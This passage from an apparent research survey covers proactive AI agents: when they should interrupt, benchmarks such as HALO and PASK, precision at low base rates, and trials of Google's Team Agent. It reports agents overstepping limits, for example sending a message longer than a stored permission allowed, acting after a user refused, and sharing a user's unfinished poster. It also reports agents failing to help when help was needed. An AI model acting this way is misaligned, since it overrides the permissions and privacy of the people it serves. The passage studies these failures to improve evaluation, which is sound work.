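An agent cannot look up q, so researchers have tried to estimate it. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) describes methods for weighing the harm of delaying an alert against the disruption of interrupting, based on the user's activity and the content of the message. Iqbal and Bailey later showed empirically that the timing of notifications matters, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts.

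In *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026), Tao An surveyed this older research alongside recent work on always-on assistants, such as those in smart glasses, and found that the two almost never cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously defined the drawbacks of interrupting a user, but had no agents that could do much with the definition. Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents but have considered the drawbacks only piecemeal. Some penalise false alarms, while others consider mental load, breaches of social norms or computing time, and nobody has combined them.

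The survey treats evaluation as the main obstacle. Developers of mobile health apps can randomize when the app sends a prompt, then measure a validated outcome soon afterwards. General assistants have no comparable outcome, so there is no agreed reward for training an agent to choose when to intervene. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalizes interruptions.

In *Time and Space* (2026), an agent gives a reminder only if a task is unfinished, its deadline is near, and the expected value of acting exceeds the harm of interrupting. The design leaves others to specify both quantities. In *PRISM* (2026), by contrast, Fu, Tan and colleagues set a threshold based on the harm from missed help and false alarms, and they report 22.78% fewer false alarms. Their agent compares this threshold with the probability that the user will accept an offer. That probability takes account of whether the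 user wants help, but, as with the "Accept" button, the offer itself can lead the user to accept.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the burden of questions directly. It penalizes an agent one unit for each question, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if it is avoidable, meaning the agent could have found the answer itself or didn't need it. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but asking them to approve a replacement product is not, because only the customer can approve it.

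Two annotators compared pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they chose the one with the higher burden score 75% of the time. The avoidability of the questions alone predicted their choices almost as well, at 73.6%, but question length was little better than chance, at 56.7%. The annotators were reading transcripts, so they did not experience the interruptions themselves.

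For the hotel agent, this suggests that q depends on which question the agent asks. The agent should search the inbox for the colleague's request before asking whose trip this is. If it finds none, "Is this trip for you?" is a better question than "Would you like help with hotels?", because the answer distinguishes between the two most likely goals.

Zhang and colleagues also limited how many questions eight models could ask simulated customers. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session and scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks. A limit of one question reduced the demand on customers' attention by 73% and the score by 7.1 points, while a limit of three reduced them by 36% and 2.8 points. The limit of three was worthwhile for any user who would give up about two points of task success to avoid one unit of attention demand. Few studies give even a rough estimate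 of this trade-off.

The models differed greatly in how much they gained from asking questions. On telephone support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6-Astra averaged 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single limit for all agents would therefore hold back those that ask useful questions.

The form of an interruption may matter too. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a speech agent in group conversations. The agent first spoke as soon as it had something to say, then in the next part raised a hand and waited for permission. Its average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, though participants rated the appropriateness of its timing similarly in both parts. The hand-raising part always came second, so participants may simply have got used to the agent.

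In physical tasks, a badly timed interruption can also cause mistakes. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people following instructions from a mixed-reality headset, for example to assemble a badge. They tested when models would have given the next instruction without being asked. Across 1,179 steps, they measured how much of the possible time saving each model achieved and how often it would have moved on when the step was not correctly finished.

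| Method | Possible time saving achieved | Steps with a wrongly timed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, checking video every second | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, choosing when to check again | 31.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, checking an image every second | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| An expert's time for the step plus 10 seconds | 23.6% | 18.7% |

The video method had the best accuracy and saved the most time, but it would have given the instruction at the wrong time in almost half the steps. Letting Gemini choose when to check reduced the time saving by 13 percentage points but avoided more than three-quarters of those errors. Most designers would probably accept that trade, but if they had compared only accuracy, they would have chosen the video method. These models are older than today's best, and the test was offline, so nobody measured how wrongly timed instructions affect people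 in the middle of a task.

### How far agents go in HALO

The most detailed evidence on how current agents choose comes from a benchmark published in October 2026. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, had a language model write 400 scenarios set in the lives of 50 invented people, and human reviewers checked each scenario. The scenarios cover ten areas of life and four types of need:

- Dependency: something needed for a future activity is missing.
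- Blockage: an activity under way cannot continue.
- Risk: something may go wrong but has not done so yet.
- Opportunity: the user could benefit but would lose nothing by missing out.

Each scenario consists of four to six events, such as an arriving message or a new calendar entry. At any point the agent sees only the events so far. It can search the person's email, calendar, chat, contacts, wallet, database and text files as often as it likes. It then gives one command or does nothing. The designers built each scenario to include a point when help would be too early and a later point when it would be too late. At least one fact that the decision depends on is in the database or files, not in the events.

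HALO sorts responses into four levels. At L0 the agent only observes or searches. At L1 it draws the user's attention to something, at L2 it prepares something such as a draft, and at L3 it takes an action with outside effects, such as sending a message or paying. HALO has no separate level for questions. The agent can notify the user but cannot receive a reply, so HALO does not test asking and then acting, which was often the best option in the hotel example.

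The researchers collected 800 responses from each of ten models. Twenty annotators judged the 8,000 responses, with a single annotator judging all the models' responses to each scenario. They accepted silence when help was not warranted and labelled it "inaction" when help was warranted. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it was premature or belated and whether it was insufficient or excessive.

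| Model | Silent (L0) | Acted (L3) | Premature | Excessive | Inaction | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini3.8-Flash | 30.13% | 10.25% | 10.50% | 7.00% | 7.38% | 72.88% |
| Claude-Opus5.5 | 31.75% | 15.13% | 10.88% | 8.38% | 6.75% | 69.75% |
| Grok4.7 | 3.63% | 17.88% | 21.38% | 14.63% | 0.88% | 65.25% |
| DeepSeekV4-Pro | 2.63% | 15.63% | 24.25% | 16.13% | 0.13% | 56.63% |
| Gemini3.1-Pro | 3.88% | 29.88% | 27.63% | 19.25% | 0.13% | 55.75% |
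| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.38% | 27.38% | 25.38% | 19.75% | 0.00% | 55.13% |
| GLM5.3-Flash | 4.88% | 18.63% | 23.88% | 18.25% | 0.75% | 54.13% |
| GPT5.6-Luna | 2.50% | 7.25% | 26.25% | 14.75% | 0.13% | 51.75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.63% | 6.00% | 22.50% | 11.75% | 9.63% | 41.50% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.00% | 12.88% | 27.75% | 17.25% | 1.50% | 30.38% |

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and 2,188 of these (61.20%) were premature, excessive or both. Such responses made up more than half of the rejections in every type of need and every area of life, though not for every model. Premature help was almost three times as common as belated help. The two best models were premature or excessive least often.

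Reminders (L1) made up 69% of all responses and preparation (L2) only 4%. The agents rarely took steps like preparing a shortlist, which was a useful middle option in the hotel example.

Qwen3.8-27B had an inaction rate of zero only because it almost always intervened, like GPT-4o-mini on Tang and colleagues' recordings.

### Restraint, evidence and permission

Pei and colleagues compared pairs of models at the same moments in the same scenarios. Across 623 shared moments, Gemini3.1-Pro's intervention rate was 28.89 percentage points higher than Gemini3.8-Flash's, but its share of acceptable responses was 14.77 points lower. Additional good interventions raised that share by 5.94 points, while acting when it should have stayed silent lowered it by 20.71 points.

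The comparison of two Qwen models showed the opposite. Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27.36 points more often than Qwen3.5-9B and scored 14.43 points higher. The smaller model often failed to help or helped too little. The larger one made those errors 17.91 points less often, but it helped too early or too much 5.97 points more often. The models in each pair differ in more than their readiness to act, so neither result shows what would happen if a builder changed only the threshold for acting.

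Gemini3.8-Flash ran more search commands before rightly staying silent than before its acceptable interventions, with averages of 16.74 and 14.65. All ten models stayed silent more often for opportunities than for dependencies. This fits the expected-utility rule, because missing an optional benefit usually harms the user less than missing something they need.

Models that searched in more rounds tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.885 across the ten tested. Stronger models may search more, so the researchers also looked at reminders alone. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders when the agent had read something in the files or database and 40.8% when it had not. They judged 5.2% of the first group and 15.5% of the second insufficient. When the researchers compared reminders at the same points and adjusted for differences between models, the acceptance rate was 9.25 percentage points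 higher when the agent had read local content. This is still an association, but searching the user's files takes little effort and doesn't interrupt anyone.

Some responses came at the right time but still failed. Just over half of the rejected reminders in this group gave too little help, while 76% of the rejected L3 actions went too far. In one family scenario, a stored permission allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Both models found this restriction in the files. Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude-Opus5.5 added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator marked its message as excessive. The user had not permitted the longer message, although it might well have been more useful to the recipient.

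HALO's scenarios are constructed, so its percentages do not show how often these needs or errors occur in ordinary life. A different mix of scenarios could make agents look too timid. The environment also resets each time, so HALO does not capture how users would respond or how they would feel after repeated reminders in one day. The annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, and a response that one user finds useful may seem intrusive to another. Each response received only one verdict, so the results cannot show how often annotators would have disagreed. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which studies group chats, instead keeps an agent's contribution fixed and compares its timing with judgements from the people in the chat.

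### Misreadings and poor decisions

Claude-Opus5.5 read the situation correctly but made a poor decision with the "kitchen sneakers" message. It had the exact limit in its input and exceeded it, so better goal inference would not have helped. Most of HALO's labels are less informative, because either a misreading or a poor decision could lead to them.

| Label | As a misreading | As a poor decision on a correct reading |
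|---|---|---|
| Premature | The agent infers a need that has not arisen | It expects the need correctly but acts too early |
| Belated | It infers that help would still be useful | It infers that the moment has passed but acts anyway |
| Excessive | It infers that the user wants more than they do | It has found the limit but goes beyond it |
| Insufficient | It infers only part of what the user needs | It infers the need correctly but gives too little help |
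| Inaction | It infers that there is no need | It infers the need but decides against helping |

Annotators could also flag other problems, and did so for 1,000 of the rejected responses. The 291 "irrelevant actions" are the most likely to be misreadings, since they did not address the current need, though an agent might have inferred the need correctly and chosen a useless remedy. The 128 factual contradictions are closer to perception errors. Another 503 responses relied on unsupported evidence, so the agent may have made up a detail or read too much into a real one.

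The 61.20% figure therefore shows that agents overreach, but not how often they misread the user. HALO instructs the agent to keep its judgement of the situation out of its answer, so annotators see its searches and actions but not the need it inferred. If the agent also had to state that need, annotators could judge the inference separately from the action. The stated need might not be the real basis for the action, as with GPT-4o's explanations in the planning tests, but it would still reveal some clear misreadings.

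### The risk of being too cautious

HALO's results could encourage builders to make agents hold back, but staying silent can also be a mistake. In HALO, about a quarter of Gemini3.8-Flash's silences were wrong, as were about a fifth of Claude-Opus5.5's and nearly half of Qwen3.5-9B's.

Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROPER Agents* that clarifying questions burden users and still miss needs the users have not thought of. They propose a system that looks for such needs itself. Two of them, Kaur and Shah, also wrote the position paper on unformed goals.

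PROPER starts with an ordinary answer to the user's request. A model trained on successful conversations lists the considerations that the user mentioned and others that may matter. The system then selects a limited number, favouring those that are likely to be relevant and do not repeat each other. Finally, it adds them to the answer and asks at most one clarifying question.

In one example, a user with type 1 diabetes asked what was likely to happen if they caught the coronavirus. A small Llama model without PROPER described the general risk and explained how the virus spreads. With PROPER, the answer also covered blood sugar, vaccination, precautions and other conditions that raise the risk.

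The researchers tested PROPER on medical questions, programming problems and shopping requests. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 5 and chose the better of each pair.

| Base model | Task | Score without PROPER | Score with PROPER | Comparisons PROPER won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Medical | 2.19 | 3.86 | 89.48% |
| | Programming | 1.26 | 2.13 | 84.49% |
| | Shopping | 2.34 | 4.06 | 93.17% |
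| Qwen-8B | Medical | 2.93 | 4.03 | 81.27% |
| | Programming | 2.24 | 2.84 | 75.24% |
| | Shopping | 3.12 | 4.29 | 87.50% |

The paper's headline figure of 84% is the share of comparisons that PROPER won, not an 84% improvement in quality. The gains were smaller in programming, where the task already specifies most of what matters.

The researchers also varied the settings that control how many unstated considerations PROPER brings in. On medical questions, bringing in fewer lowered the score from 4.00 to 3.70 with Llama and from 4.15 to 3.91 with Qwen. On shopping questions, it raised the score from 3.96 to 4.17 with Llama and from 3.71 to 3.80 with Qwen, so the figures do not support the researchers' claim that shopping follows the same pattern. More initiative seems to help where people overlook risks, but it may not help someone choosing a product.

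GPT-5 judged all of this, and a language model may rate fuller answers higher than a busy reader would. No users rated whether the additions were welcome. The people in the test had also already asked for something, so the extra advice took some reading time but did not interrupt them. In terms of the hotel example, q was close to zero. PROPER's results support including more in an answer the user has requested, but they are weak evidence for interrupting people more often.

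Zhang and colleagues' shopping test gives better evidence that agents miss needs. The simulated shopper's first request left out an average of 7.1 requirements, such as a size or a price limit, which the shopper revealed only when asked. Even with no limit on questions, the agents uncovered only 31.1% of these requirements. They could have learned more without asking more often, because the shopper would answer about several requirements in one reply.

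## Testing an agent for misreadings before release

HALO's annotators found that agents often help too early or too much, but their verdicts could not show how often an agent had misread the user. A builder can measure that rate for a particular agent before release, using recorded or scripted situations. The builder starts by choosing a label and ends with tests in which the cues stay the same but their meaning changes.

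### Choose the label

An evaluator can call something a misreading only by comparing it with a label, and each source of labels misses something.

| Source of the label | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own statement | Covers purposes that leave no trace on the screen | Goals the user has not put into words |
| The user's later behaviour | Needs no questions | Help the user wanted but never looked for |
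| A simulated persona | The right answer is known, and the test can be repeated | Anything the persona's author did not think of |
| An outside judge | Covers expectations that most users share | Private reasons |

The most direct label for a user's goal is the user's own statement of it. In March and April 2024, a smartphone manufacturer collected such statements from 90 people. Whenever a participant switched apps, a dialog box prompted them to write briefly what they intended to do in the new app. Recording software then saved screenshots and the participant's actions until the next switch. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) turned these records into a benchmark with 13,149 real intentions, or about 146 per person.

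Another 59,362 intentions, 82% of the total, are synthetic. A language model invented them for various personas, and a software agent carried them out on simulated phones. Yan and colleagues used the synthetic intentions only for training and tested their models on the real ones.

The models had two tasks. In the first, a model received descriptions of a user's taps and typing and had to work out what the user was doing. In the second, it received the user's recent intentions and had to predict the next one. The table shows the best result in each column, so the figures in a row can come from different models.

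| | Understanding: similarity to the user's statement | Prediction: similarity to the user's statement | Prediction: correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model without training on the benchmark | 0.32 | 0.36 | 48.5% |
| Best model after training on it | 0.50 | 0.42 | 54.2% |

The similarity score compares the meanings of two sentences, and identical sentences score 1, so a score of 0.50 does not mean half the answers were right. Yan and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the model correctly identified where each intention began and ended. Most of the low-scoring answers were too general or left out details, and fewer were plainly wrong.

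The similarity score can also be too high when the agent has misread the goal. "Find a hotel for my trip" and "find a hotel for a colleague's trip" are nearly the same sentence, so they would probably get a high score even if the user meant one and the agent inferred the other. In cases like this, a person should check whether the agent's answer contains the detail that distinguishes the likely goals.

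The statements may not contain that detail. Yan and colleagues define an intention by the app, the operation and its purpose, as in ordering a latte without ice through a delivery app. Someone comparing hotels could write "look for hotels in Leeds" without saying who the trip was for, so a builder who collects statements should also ask what the task is for. Participants wrote their statements when they opened the app, so some may have changed their minds later. Those who opened it out of habit may have had to invent a reason.

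Models trained on the benchmark did worse with new people. For ten participants left out of the training data, the best model's accuracy on the category fell from 54.2% to 43.6%. A builder should also test the agent on users left out of training, because every customer will be new to it at first.

The user's later behaviour is easier to collect, as with Tang and colleagues' records of when people turned to an AI assistant. But if an agent offers welcome help to someone who never opened a chatbot, a test based on this behaviour wrongly counts the offer as a false alarm. To estimate how often this happens, a builder can show users, at the end of the day, a few moments when they didn't turn to an assistant and ask whether they would have accepted help.

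An evaluator who tests an agent with a simulated persona writes the user's preferences in advance. Chen and colleagues give each persona's profile only to the language model that plays the user, so the agent has to infer the preferences from a log of the persona's past actions. *π-BENCH* (2026) uses five professional personas, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, whose requests leave out requirements such as a file-naming rule from an earlier session. These personas make tests repeatable, but their preferences are always settled, so they are a poor test of how an agent treats someone who is undecided.

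The labels for ProactiveBench, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, came from outside judges. A model trained to imitate those judges scored each agent's proposals. The best agent, which the researchers had trained, reached an F1 of 66.47%.

Testers can usefully collect labels from both users and outside judges for some situations. If the judges all agree with each other but not with the user, the cues suggest the wrong goal even to people. The golf photographs would probably be such a case. These situations are useful for the later tests.

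### Set the base rate

Even with good labels, a test that contains too many moments of need can make an agent look far more useful than it would be in daily life. In Tang and colleagues' test, which had about as many moments with a need as without one, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 81.1% of the needs, and 60.8% of its interventions were right.

Suppose the test had 100 moments with a need and 100 without. The model caught 81.1 needs, which made up 60.8% of its interventions, so it intervened 81.1 / 0.608 = 133.4 times. The other 52.3 interventions were false alarms, so it intervened at about 52% of the moments without a need. These figures imply an overall accuracy of 64.4%, which matches the published result.

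Precision for any other mix of moments follows from

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the share of needs the agent catches, f is the share of moments without a need at which it intervenes, and b is the base rate, the share of all moments that involve a need.

| Share of moments with a need | Precision with r = 81.1% and f = 52.3% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60.8% |
| 10% | 14.7% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
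| 1% | 1.5% |

If users needed help in 1% of moments, the agent would catch 81 of the 100 needs in 10,000 moments and raise about 5,180 false alarms. An agent that decided every five minutes whether to offer help would make 96 decisions in an eight-hour day. The user would need help at about one of those moments and would get about 50 unwanted offers.

This is a pessimistic case, because the researchers chose difficult moments for the examples where the user needed no help. An ordinary day contains many easier ones, such as when the user is watching a film, and the agent would probably raise fewer false alarms at those. But for half of its offers to be right at a base rate of 1%, its false alarm rate would have to fall very far, to about 0.8% or less of the moments when the user needs no help.

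The 1% is also only an assumption, and a builder can replace it with a measurement. Volunteers can run the agent for a week or two with its interventions switched off, so that it logs what it would have done without showing them offers that could influence what they do. They then label a sample of moments. Needs may be too rare for a simple random sample to include many, so it is better for the builder to sample separately from the moments when the agent would have intervened and the moments when it would have stayed silent, then weight each group by its real size.

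### Score help and silence separately

The formula requires two separate results, the share of needs the agent catches and the share of other moments at which it intervenes. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results in this form. Its test has 100 real conversations from work, learning and daily life, totaling 3,936 turns. At each turn the model either offers help or stays silent, and help is needed at 41.9% of the turns. The people who supplied the conversations, or others familiar with the subject, corrected the labels. GPT-5.2 judged whether the help was right.

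The last column of the table is calculated with the formula, counting every mistake at a turn without a need as a false alarm.

| Model | Right when help was needed | Right when it was not | Average of the two | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% | 5.3% |
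| GPT-5-Nano | 71.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 57.1% | 83.4% | 70.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.3% | 90.9% | 61.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 29.1% | 93.1% | 61.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 18.8% | 85.4% | 52.1% | 1.3% |

Many of the models did well at either staying silent or helping, but not both. Qwen3.5-Flash was right on 93.1% of the turns that needed no help but only 29.1% of those that did. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's average across the two kinds of turn was barely above the 50% that a program would get by never speaking. Xie and colleagues tried three prompts with each model, ranging from encouraging it to help to restraining it, and reported the best result, so rewording the prompt did not remove the imbalance.

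IntentFlow, the researchers' own model, was the most balanced. They trained it on about 2,000 other conversations from the same group of 143 users, so its lead may come partly from training on similar data. Most of the other models are small and fast, and newer models may do better.

Which model is best depends on how common needs are. Claude-Haiku-4.5 is only sixth by average, but it would have the highest precision if needs were rare, because it raises the fewest false alarms. It would also miss more than 60% of the needs. Before choosing a model, a builder has to decide whether false alarms or missed needs would do more harm.

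DeepSeek-V3.2 intervened too often in Tang and colleagues' test and too rarely in this one. The two tests used different material and instructions, so a model's tendency to intervene in one product is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Builders should measure that tendency with their own prompt and data.

An agent's performance can also fall as a session gets longer. In the first four turns of a conversation, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-Mini both averaged about 86%. By turns 57 to 60, roughly half an hour in, both averages had fallen to about 70%. Gemini-3-Flash's rate of correctly staying silent had dropped from 96.2% to 72.9%. GPT-5-Mini still stayed silent correctly about 90% of the time, but the share of needs it handled correctly had dropped from 80.3% to 51.0%. Short test sessions would miss both problems, and the averages alone would not distinguish them.

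Agents that ask permission also need to be scored on whether they stop after a refusal. Chen and colleagues report this score, along with how often agents act when they should and how often they stay silent when they should. Qwen3.5-397B stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases where it should have and stopped after 75.0% of refusals, but it acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most balanced and acted in 70.8% of the cases that called for action.

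Completing a task is also different from finding out what the user needs. In *π-BENCH*, the simulated user eventually supplies any requirement the agent has not asked about or met, so a passive agent can still do the work. With the researcher persona, DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered or met only 29.0% of the unstated requirements on its own initiative but satisfied 66.9% of the checklist for the finished work. A builder who checked only the finished work would not see how much the user had to explain.

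### Sort the failures from the logs

Scores show how often an agent fails, but someone has to read the logs to find out why. Chen and colleagues read every failure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in situations where the user had given no instruction. The model failed about 20 of these 64 tasks, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of failure | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
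| Unwarranted intervention: the agent acted when it should not have | 60% | 12 |
| False passivity: it did nothing when it should have acted | 20% | 4 |
| Navigation failure: it made a mistake while operating the phone | 15% | 3 |
| Action after refusal: it carried on after the user said no | 5% | 1 |

Only about three of the 20 failures came from operating the phone, so training this agent to navigate apps better would have fixed few of them. The exact shares mean little, because moving a single case from one category to another would change each category's share by five percentage points.

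Like HALO's labels, these categories do not separate misreadings from poor decisions. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look at what information the agent had, what it looked up, and what it seems to have inferred.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, read 156 logs in this way. Their benchmark has 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone and tests whether an agent works out what the user expects but hasn't said. Each scenario starts with a request, so the benchmark does not test whether the agent knows when to offer help.

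In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague and asks the agent to connect the colleague's AirPods so they can each use one. The phone is set to stereo, so each earbud would play only one channel. Its sound balance is also set well to the right, so the left earbud would be quiet. To pass, the agent must connect the AirPods, switch to mono, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes. If the agent only connected the AirPods, it would follow the request, but one person would struggle to hear.

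The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and another passed, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents fail with ordinary requests.

The 156 logs came from cases in which a model met some requirements but not others, although it could have found the information it needed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter saw three recurring problems:

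- The agent acted on what it saw at the start without checking things such as the calendar.
- It switched on the main feature but missed other settings that the feature depended on.
- It changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

The AirPods scenario also shows a limit of labels from outside judges. The experts who reviewed it agreed that the balance should be centred, but some people shift the balance because they hear less well in one ear. Such a user would want the old setting back after the podcast, but the scoring does not require the agent to restore it.

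Background sound can cause a similar mistake. Suppose someone plays a recording of rain while working and asks the agent to remove distractions. The agent correctly detects the sound but turns it off as a distraction, although the user was playing it to help them concentrate. If the agent's log shows that the user starts the recording every morning before opening their work, the agent misread evidence it already had. Without that history, it lacked the information it needed and could have asked the user.

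### Find the faulty step

A reviewer reading a log can still misjudge the cause. It is more reliable to correct one part of the agent's input and run the case again. Suppose the charity worker is waiting for spending figures from the finance office, and the agent offers to finish the budget paragraph with last year's numbers. The tester adds these corrections in order, one at a time, until the agent responds properly.

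| What the tester adds | Likely fault if this fixes the response |
|---|---|
| A correct description of the screen and calendar | The agent's record of the scene was wrong |
| The unanswered request to the finance office | The agent lacked this fact or did not use it |
| The goal: to finish the section with this year's figures | The agent misread the goal |
| The need: to know when the figures arrive | The agent understood the goal but not what help was useful |
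| The action: watch the inbox and tell the user | The agent chose the wrong intervention |

If the response is still wrong after the last correction, the agent has trouble carrying out the action.

Yan and colleagues made two substitutions of this kind. Normally, a vision model describes each tap, and a second model infers the user's intention from the descriptions. When they replaced the best vision model's descriptions with reference ones, the similarity between the inferred and stated intentions rose only from 0.45 to 0.49. Most of the shortfall therefore arose after the description step, although some of it came from answers that were correct but too general.

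The second substitution tested the whole process, from predicting the user's next intention to carrying it out on a phone. The best combination of models completed 22.7% of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the true intention, the same phone-operating model completed 47.6%. Wrong predictions therefore accounted for about 25 failures in every 100 tasks, but about 52 tasks failed even with the right intention, so a builder would also need to improve the model that operates the phone.

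Xu and colleagues studied needs that arise long before the user can act on them. They tested agents first on correct written descriptions of events, then on real video and audio for a subset of the cases. With recordings, their own system's F1 fell from 75.2% to 65.5%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 65.5% to 55.2%. Imperfect perception probably explains most of this loss of about ten points, though the two sets of cases were not identical. Their system found the earlier event in which the need arose about as often from recordings (83.1%) as from text (81.3%). The loss therefore seems to have come mainly from judging the situation with poorer descriptions, and less from failing to find the right memory.

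An agent can also store a fact but fail to retrieve it when it matters. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their system that searched only for past events resembling the present one. It retrieved the relevant event 99.5% of the time when they asked it directly about past events, but it retrieved the event behind the user's need only 26.0% of the time when it had just the present situation to go on. After a missed need, a tester can therefore ask the agent about the relevant fact directly, for example whether the user has run out of oat milk. If the agent answers correctly, it has stored the fact but does not retrieve it at the right time.

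When the tester adds a fact at the top of the prompt, the agent may respond better simply because the fact is easier to notice there than among 200 other events. The tester should check whether the fact was already in the input. If it was, the agent had the evidence and failed to use it. As a control, the tester should also add an unrelated fact of the same length in another run, to see whether any extra text changes the response.

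Each version should also run several times, because small differences may be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues removed irrelevant entries from users' logs, three agents did worse by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, or only about four to seven of the 150 tasks. It is hard to see why irrelevant entries would help, so these drops may be random variation.

### Keep the cues and change the meaning

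An agent may pass all the tests described so far by learning what people usually want in a given scene. To check whether it considers the particular user, a tester can keep the present scene the same and change only what it means for that user.

Xu and colleagues' benchmark tests agents for misreadings with 250 scenarios, each in four versions. Three of the versions end at the same moment, such as when the user passes the grocery shop, and share almost all of the roughly 200 events before it. The agent can tell only from an earlier event whether the user still needs a reminder.

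An agent that looks only at the present cannot tell these three versions apart. ContextAgent, an earlier system that was given only the current moment and the user's profile in this test, met 22.8% of the needs and raised false alarms in 43.3% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Xu and colleagues pool the versions in their scores. Under a stricter score, an agent would pass a scenario only if it responded correctly to every version, so it could not pass by always speaking or always staying silent.

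Chen and colleagues keep the situation the same and change the person, as in their office-coffee task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score ranged from 71.7% to 79.4% across the four personas. Seed 2.0 Pro scored 71.3% for the researcher but only 48.5% for the grandmother, the hardest persona for the models on average. The models may be relying on the habits of a typical office worker. However, the personas did not all receive the same tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

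In both benchmarks, something in the record distinguishes the versions. A tester should also include pairs in which nothing does. For example, two users have the same golf photographs, but one plays and the other goes to watch a child. No agent can infer the right goal for both from the photographs, so the tester should check whether the agent recognises this. An agent that does could ask who plays, offer something useful to both users, such as directions to the course, or stay silent. An agent that confidently suggests tee times to both would be right about one and earn half marks under ordinary scoring. The tester should count both suggestions as failures, because the agent had no basis for either.

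## Trials with users, and ways to let them correct the agent

Tests on recorded or scripted situations can show how often an agent misreads people, but not whether people then correct the agent, ignore it, or avoid it. In several trials published since 2025, people used proactive agents in their own work for between a few days and five months. Researchers have also tried three ways to let users correct an agent: showing them what it has inferred, making its offers easier to answer, and having it learn from their reactions.

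### An AI teammate at Google

In the longest trial, more than 20 teams at Google used Team Agent over five months (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*). The agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to chats, documents and code as it would a colleague. It answered requests and also filed bugs, scheduled meetings and created documents on its own judgement. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

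One participant had an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder and didn't want anyone to see it yet. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then shared the link.

The agent was right that the poster was in the folder, that the team had access to it, and that somebody had asked about it. But a person who "can't wait" to show something usually isn't showing it yet, and the colleague had asked for news, not the file.

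Other participants described similar mistakes. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it reported differences between successive drafts as contradictions. One morning, a group of developers found many of these comments and lost time going through them. The agent also turned brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It mistook an exchange of views in a chat for a disagreement and offered to set up a meeting. One participant pointed out that somebody then had to decline a meeting that neither colleague had wanted. The agent also missed the sarcasm in a joke and sent someone a private message about the joke's tone.

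The same readiness to act was sometimes useful. The agent found a bug using an approach that one participant thought no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

Users had several ways to limit the agent, but each had a weakness. They could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. This would have protected the poster only if its author had foreseen the problem. Teams could list who was willing to receive private messages, but one participant didn't remember anyone agreeing to receive them. Another said they had asked the agent to respond less. It answered "Sure", but the participant didn't know where it had stored the instruction or how to check.

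Several participants thought an agent should get more freedom to act only as it proves reliable. One team treated Team Agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where mistakes were easy to fix. Qadri and colleagues recommend releasing proactive abilities gradually, though they did not compare this with full autonomy from the start. The agent's skills were also uneven. One participant noted that agents can be great at debugging and still get social norms wrong, so success at one kind of task is a poor reason to trust an agent with another. A team could instead expand the agent's freedom separately for each kind of action.

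The interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. The researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, and they relied on what those people remembered. Eight of the 17 had used it for a month or less, and only four for the full five months.

### Writing partners that offer help unasked

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, counted how people responded to offers of help. In their study at Google DeepMind, they gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor for a week and let them create writing "partners". Each partner had a role, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and a plain-language condition for stepping in, such as when a claim lacked an example.

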